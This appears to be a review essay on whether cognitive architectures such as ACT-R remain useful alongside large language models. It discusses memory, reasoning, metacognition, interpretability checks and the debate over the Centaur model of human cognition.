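In the earlier example, two chunks had outcomes of 10 and 1 and a blended value of 9.0. If a feature is 0 in chunk 1, 1 in chunk 2 and 0.5 in the current situation, both chunks lose 0.5 units of activation, so the blended value is still 9.0. If the feature's current value rises to 0.6, chunk 1 fits less well, chunk 2 fits better, and the blended value drops to about 8.8. The feature's salience at 0.5 is −1.8 per unit. A second feature with the same value in both chunks would have zero salience, because changing its current value would affect both activations equally.

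Salience is a real explanation of a blending agent's decision because it comes from the equation that produced the decision. Mitsopoulos and colleagues apply it to their mask-wearing agents. They also change inputs by hand, such as a state's lean toward Trump in the 2016 election, to see how the predictions change. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes a similar use in cybersecurity, where salience shows how an ACT-R model of human decision-makers weighs the features of a possible attack.

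In 2019, Somers, Mitsopoulos, Lebiere and Thomson used salience to explain the decisions of a different system, a neural network trained by trial and error. According to Dancy and Workman's *On integrating generative models into cognitive architectures for improved computational sociocultural representations*, Somers and colleagues recorded the network's actions, represented them as symbols in an ACT-R model, and computed which features were salient for each action.

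The explanation is less secure here because it describes the ACT-R model's account of the network. Two systems can make the same choices using different features, so a feature that matters in ACT-R may not matter in the network. The method also needs a manageable list of features, which a game may provide but a paragraph of text does not. Dancy and Workman suggest extending the method to generative models and acknowledge that success would depend on the task and on finding suitable features.

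### Assessing one model with another

Wei and colleagues, including Lebiere, offer a more general scheme called TRAP, which stands for transparency, reasoning, adaptation and perception. They write an ordinary AI system as y = f(x), where x is the input, y is the output and f has parameters θ, such as a network's weights. A metacognitive system adds a function g that assesses f, and where g is placed depends on its purpose.

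| Area | Form | Role of g |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | g(f(x), θ) | Explains an output from the output itself and the parameters |
| Reasoning | f(x; g(θ)) | Feeds an assessment of the system into its decision |
| Adaptation | f′(x; g(f(x), θ)) | Guides a changed version of the system, f′, after assessing the original |
| Perception | f(g(x), x) | Estimates how reliable the system's own senses are |

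The notation shows where an assessment enters, but not how to produce a good one. The paper's best evidence comes from a neural network that classified movements from location data. Researchers learned rules that described when the network failed and used them to correct its output. This improved on the best existing results and also helped with data unlike the training data. The results are a good argument for checking a network with readable rules, but the method didn't require a cognitive architecture. It also relied on cases with known answers, which are harder to obtain for open-ended text.

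Wei and colleagues also cite a system in which g is itself a transformer, so a user would have to understand two networks. They list making the metacognitive process interpretable as an open problem.

Thomson and Bastian suggest that an architecture could act as an arbiter of a language model's output. It would model what the user wants and knows, and pass on only the right kind of information. Architectures can learn some tasks of this sort from very little data. In one study that Lebiere co-wrote, an instance-based model learned to classify network traffic from nine normal examples and one example of each of nine kinds of attack, and it performed about as well as standard methods. But Thomson and Bastian call it "primarily speculation" that an architecture could catch facts a language model has invented.

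Thomson and Bastian also distinguish trustworthiness from trust. A trustworthy system is reliable, accurate, fair and explainable. Trust is a person's willingness to accept risk by handing over some decisions, and people tend to trust AI too little at first and too much with experience. Thomson and Bastian expect that tailoring answers to the user would do much to support trust, but tailoring can also make a wrong answer more convincing. An arbiter would need to make people trust the system only as much as its reliability warrants, and they report no test of that.

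### What a readable controller leaves opaque

In the inspecting layout, a log could record each query the architecture sent to the language model, the model's output and the rule used to accept it. This would help an investigator find where an error entered the system, but it would not explain why the model produced that output. The architecture may also be hard to interpret, since its learning modules represent knowledge in a non-intuitive way, according to the 2024 survey. A decision blended from hundreds of chunks can be explained exactly, but the explanation would be long.

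Dancy and Workman warn that generative models absorb social assumptions from their training data, including assumptions about whose humanity counts and which people are the norm. An architecture that uses such a model as a source of knowledge takes in these assumptions too. A log could even hide the problem, because a stereotype stored as a chunk looks like any other fact in memory.

Psychologically-Valid Generative Agents would be especially exposed to this risk. Mitsopoulos and colleagues propose filling the agents' memories partly with what a language model has learned about how group identity relates to behavior. A simulation built this way could return the model's stereotypes as findings about a population.

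Dancy and Workman still favor integration, because people live among these assumptions and a realistic model of human behavior may need to represent them. They also suggest using cognitive models as simulated users to audit a language model on a large scale before human auditors take over. They warn, however, that companies could use such audits to appear ethical.

Researchers can also try to interpret a network's internal activity. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) proposes extracting symbols from this activity in a model that controls a robot and passing them to a cognitive architecture. The architecture would then have evidence from inside the network as well as from its output. An accurate reading of a language model's internal activity could serve as a separate check on how far to trust its answers.

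## The case that language models need no cognitive architecture, and the evidence

The hybrids described so far assume that a language model needs a separate structure to control it, check its output or store its experiences. Some language model developers expect further training to handle most of these functions and ordinary software to handle the rest.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that broad training and models' ability to learn from material in their context window may together be enough for "a country of geniuses in a data center". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel so in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He still holds the view he wrote down in 2017, that clever methods matter much less than a few ingredients, mainly computing power, large amounts of varied data, long training and an objective that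 keeps working at scale. He concedes that pre-training takes far more text than any person ever sees, but he guesses that this doesn't matter, because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, whereas a network starts from random weights.

Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, draws a similar conclusion from recent history. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), he recalls that engineers used to build elaborate systems that called a language model many times to get something like reasoning. Once OpenAI trained models to reason before answering, these systems became unnecessary and in many ways harmful. Brown expects the same to happen to most harnesses, the software that manages a model's inputs and tools, and says that "the ideal harness is no harness". An ACT-R controller would be an elaborate harness, so his argument applies to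 it. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), Brown credits progress since 2019 mainly to more data and computing power.

In a milder version of the view, language models still have software around them, but that software isn't based on a theory of the human mind. Zhang argues in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* that a powerful class of language models will consist of such software wrapped around a neural network that can call itself.

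Lebiere's side could reply by pointing to Brown's earlier work on Cicero, a program he helped build for the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero had a reasoning system that chose concrete moves and steered what the language model wrote to other players. Brown recalls that many AI safety researchers liked Cicero because people could control and interpret it. So a structure could still be worth keeping for control even if training makes it unnecessary for performance.

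Amodei and Brown are talking about how to build capable systems. Lebiere wants capable systems too, but he also wants to explain how people think. A language model could make a cognitive architecture unnecessary for building capable systems without doing much to explain human thought.

### Memory

Park's simulated town shows how little software a lasting memory requires. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, ran its 25 characters on the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each character has a list of records in plain language, such as "The refrigerator is empty". When a character has to act, the program scores every record:

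score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved the record.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives the record when the program creates it. Cleaning a room gets 2, and asking someone out on a date gets 8.
- Relevance measures how similar the record is to the current situation, using lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text.

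The program rescales each part to run from 0 to 1, adds them up, and inserts the highest-scoring records that fit into the prompt.

Recency serves the same purpose as base-level activation in ACT-R, and relevance serves the same purpose as context and similarity. Activation has no term for importance. In ACT-R, the trace of a single use halves each time its age quadruples, so old memories fade more and more slowly. In Park's program, recency halves about every 138 hours, however old the record is. Before rescaling, it falls to 0.89 after a day, 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after a month. Recency also depends only on the latest retrieval, so 50 earlier retrievals give a record no advantage, whereas each would add to its activation in ACT-R.

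Park and colleagues wanted to create believable characters, which they compare to Disney's. They present 0.995 as a setting in their program, not as an estimate of human forgetting.

The memory worked fairly well as engineering. Park's team gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and over two simulated days the characters spread the invitation and five of them turned up on time. The program also had the language model draw general conclusions from recent records two or three times a day and store them as new records. Without these "reflections", a character named Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbor he ran into most often, but with them he chose someone who shared his interest in research. However, characters sometimes failed to retrieve the right record or embellished what they remembered.

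Later systems learn from results what to store and retrieve. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures with modern agents and rated how fully the agents implement each old mechanism. Their scale runs from 0 (a similar idea or label) to 4 (a mechanism that changes with experience). Several memory systems score 4, including CURATOR, which estimates how much a stored item helps, subtracts the harm it does and divides by the space it takes up. Fan and Lan classify these systems as different solutions to the problem ACT-R addresses, not as descendants of ACT-R.

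Fan and Lan did find that no agent they reviewed ties memory, retrieval time and the value of actions together in one law, as ACT-R does through activation and utility. This probably gives Lebiere's side its best reply, which is that an architecture's value lies in how its parts fit together. However, Fan and Lan do not claim that adding this link would improve an agent, and their ratings are provisional and come from one coder. Retrieval time matters for predicting how long a person will take, but an engineer usually just wants retrieval to be fast.

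Whether an external memory refutes Lebiere depends on what counts as an architecture. Park and colleagues call their design an architecture, and they expected its memory, planning and reflection to remain useful as language models improved. It has a fixed memory, a fixed rule for retrieval and a repeating cycle, but no tested theory of human memory. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) similarly rejects the fixed rules of ACT-R and Soar as hard to scale, but gives its own agent separate modules for planning, reflecting and dreaming. These systems are good evidence against the claim that an agent needs ACT-R, but they support the broader claim that a language model needs some structure around it.

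Amodei disputes even the broader claim. He points out that a context window of a million tokens holds what a person would take days or weeks to read, and he regards longer windows as an engineering problem. Patel objects that people report worse results as contexts grow. He also argues that coding agents do well because the code acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. The second objection seems right, since a codebase is a written record outside the network, much like the records in Park's town.

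### Reasoning

The symposium's complaint that language models could not revise their reasoning was soon out of date. Brown told Latent Space that in October or November 2023, around the time of the symposium, he became convinced that OpenAI's work on reasoning was a major advance. He had already seen that thinking before acting helped programs that played poker, the card game Hanabi and Diplomacy as much as making them 1,000 to 100,000 times larger would have. Amodei told Patel that when training rewards a model for reaching a goal, such as the right answer to a mathematics contest problem, the model's score rises by about the same amount each time the training gets longer by the same factor.

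Models have also improved at long practical tasks. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour, and it has grown rapidly since.

Models can be able to do a task without doing it reliably. A model's time horizon, for example, is defined as the task length at which it fails half the time.

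Mathematics gives Lebiere's side a good example of a symbolic check on a language model, but only weak support for a cognitive one. A separate symbolic program can check a formal proof that a language model has written, which is similar to the layout in which an architecture inspects a language model's output. However, the proof checker has no goals, no memory of its experiences and no theory of human thought.

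Such checks are harder to build for tasks whose answers have no clear test. Amodei is a little less certain about tasks like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, although he says that models already generalize to them from tasks with checkable answers. As evidence for this, Brown cites Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that does well at open-ended research, where success is hard to verify. An architecture would not remove the difficulty, because someone would still have to specify what a good answer looks like.

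More reasoning also doesn't guarantee more consistent choices. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 language models choices between standard and premium products and varied the story around the purchase. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the story suggested pleasure instead of practicality. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced this effect. But people shift their choices in the same direction, and ACT-R is designed to make recall depend on context. An architecture built to resemble people might therefore well have the same weakness.

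### Metacognition

In *Not Even Wrong*, a commentary on the language model Centaur, Lebiere and eight colleagues (Orr, Cranford et al., 2025) write that Centaur is incapable of true reflection on its own operations. They call its lack of self-awareness "an intrinsic limitation of the architecture" underneath it. They argue from the design of the network and cite no experiment on this point. Steyvers and Peters conclude that people and language models can sometimes look alike in their metacognition, which counts against such a categorical claim.

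For engineering, it matters more whether a system can act on signs of its own uncertainty. Fan and Lan describe several agents that do this without a classical architecture. Depending on the agent, uncertainty can lead it to ask a person for help, use a tool, explore further or stop. These agents score 3 out of 4 because uncertainty successfully triggers a response, but they don't adjust that trigger based on experience.

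They lack a single estimate of uncertainty shared across memory, planning and action. Without one, an agent might ask for help with an ambiguous instruction and later treat a doubtful memory as fact. Rosenbloom's architecture Sigma comes closer to having one, since it uses the same representation of uncertainty for inference and decisions. The lack of a shared estimate is a better argument for integration than the claim that language models have no metacognition.

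Reasoning for longer can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Brown gives the example of someone's date of birth. Without web access, a model either has the date or doesn't, and more reasoning produces an educated guess at best. The model therefore needs a signal of whether it has the fact, much as the Wordle agent needed a signal about its own memory. Brown thinks that even a weak model could recognize that a problem is too hard and pass it to a stronger one. His interviewer replied that the weak model could also be overconfident, and Brown acknowledged a trade-off.

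In *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026), a Claude model estimated probabilities in an urn problem with an average error of only 0.001. But the uncertainty was part of the problem, so the result is little evidence that the model can judge its own reliability. Another task asks models to predict how people assessed themselves. The best open model's score is equivalent to giving each person's actual answer a probability of about 15%, compared with 13% for uniform guessing and 20% for a baseline designed for the task. The model therefore predicts human metacognition poorly, and the task does not test whether it has metacognition of its own.

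### Centaur and the explanation of behavior

The dispute over the scientific aim centers on Centaur, a language model that predicts what a person in a psychological experiment will do next from a transcript of the session so far. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. They transcribed each participant's session into text by hand, including the instructions, choices and rewards.

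Orr and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur outperformed every specialized model that Binz's team compared it with. They also praise the dataset, which puts results from many separate experiments into one format. Binz and colleagues originally called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but made a weaker claim when the paper appeared in *Nature*.

Orr, Lebiere and their colleagues reply that a model that predicts behavior without explaining the mechanism behind it is not a theory of cognition. Centaur does not specify the memories, rules or other processes by which people arrive at their choices. A theory must also rule out some patterns of behavior. ACT-R could not fit data in which unused memories grew easier to recall over time, because its activation formula makes them fade. Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if its training data contained it.

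This is a strong objection to treating the method as a theory. It is weaker against Centaur once trained, because the fixed model makes definite predictions that new experiments can contradict. Those predictions could be useful even if nobody knows why they are right. For example, they could help psychologists find regularities that their own theories miss.

Binz and colleagues also claimed that Centaur was the first model to satisfy most of the Newell Test's twelve criteria. The commentary's authors disagree, and they judge the underlying Llama network separately from the finished product. Some of their verdicts are:

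| Criterion | Llama network | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behavior | Yes | No; only longer input can add knowledge |
| Coping with error and the unexpected | Yes | Yes, but hard to judge |
| Natural language | Yes | Yes |
| Self-awareness | No | No |
| Learning from the environment | Yes, in batches | Not in the usual sense |
| Realizable in a brain | Unknown | No |

The verdict on learning is fair if learning means a lasting change, because Centaur's weights stay fixed after fine-tuning. Its predictions respond to a participant's earlier choices, but nothing carries over to the next session. The verdict on error is less consistent, because transformers get a "yes" in the table but, according to the commentary's text, have often proved unable to use even simple feedback.

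The same nine researchers went further a year later in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026). They imagine a demon that can describe any task completely, including the procedure the agent uses to perform it. For Centaur, the description is always to read some text and predict the next token. The 160 experiments form 12,720 pairs, and the demon would judge the two tasks in every pair identical. On this view, Centaur completes 160 stories about people who took part in experiments, rather than taking part in any itself.

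The argument depends heavily on the level of description. Described at a similar level, ACT-R also does the same thing in every task. It matches a rule to its buffers and fires it. ACT-R models of different tasks differ in their rules and chunks, and a network might also use different internal processes for different tasks.

There is evidence that language models develop a modular cognitive architecture on their own. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six language models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they made pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated which neurons were responsible for the change in answer. The most important neurons overlapped by 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and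 by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Replacing the activity of one task's key neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

These divisions resemble those between networks in the human brain, and nobody designed them. They are good evidence that training alone can produce structure, and they make it harder to describe everything a language model does as one procedure. But Han and colleagues found groups of neurons that specialize by subject, not separate memories, a control cycle or a rule for forgetting. Their result does not show that Centaur makes choices the way people do.

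Other experiments give reasons to doubt that it does. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the two-step task, a standard experiment on learning from rewards. Models given information about the task but not trained on it came close to Centaur's fit to human choices, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. Models without such training also matched Centaur's similarity to human brain activity. If systems with different training fit people about equally well, the fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

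The product-choice study found the same gap between behavior and mechanism in general language models. Sun and colleagues tested a theory that a story about pleasure makes a buyer care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and story showed both changes, even though the models' choices shifted in the same direction as people's. The result is evidence of a gap only if the theory is right about people.

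A model can also perform a task well without predicting people's choices well. Hou tested Minitaur, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters that Binz fine-tuned on the same data as Centaur. In a card-sorting task with four options, Minitaur predicted people's choices best among seven open models, though only slightly better than chance. The model that sorted the cards most accurately predicted people's choices worse than chance. The ranking depended partly on how Hou extracted the choices, since Minitaur was also the most accurate when every model had to choose its most probable option. In another task, a simple learning rule fitted to 25 people predicted human choices slightly better than Minitaur did, although Minitaur's training data included other participants from the same experiment.

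Many of the original experiments used pictures or timed responses, while Centaur receives only a written account. Orr and colleagues point out that Binz's team has not given people the written version, so a direct comparison with Centaur is still missing. If people behaved differently when reading about an experiment than when taking part in it, Centaur's success would show less about the original behavior.

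Rosenbloom, a member of Lebiere's circle, does not regard Centaur as a dead end. In *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025), he suggests that it may be easier to make a broad but rough system more accurate than to extend an accurate but narrow one. Centaur fits the first strategy, and ACT-R, which prioritizes modeling people accurately, fits the second. Rosenbloom still finds that language models fall short in online learning and reflection, and that their learned weights are hard to state as principles. But he judges that neither approach has been very good at producing a single system that closely matches people across a broad range of tasks.
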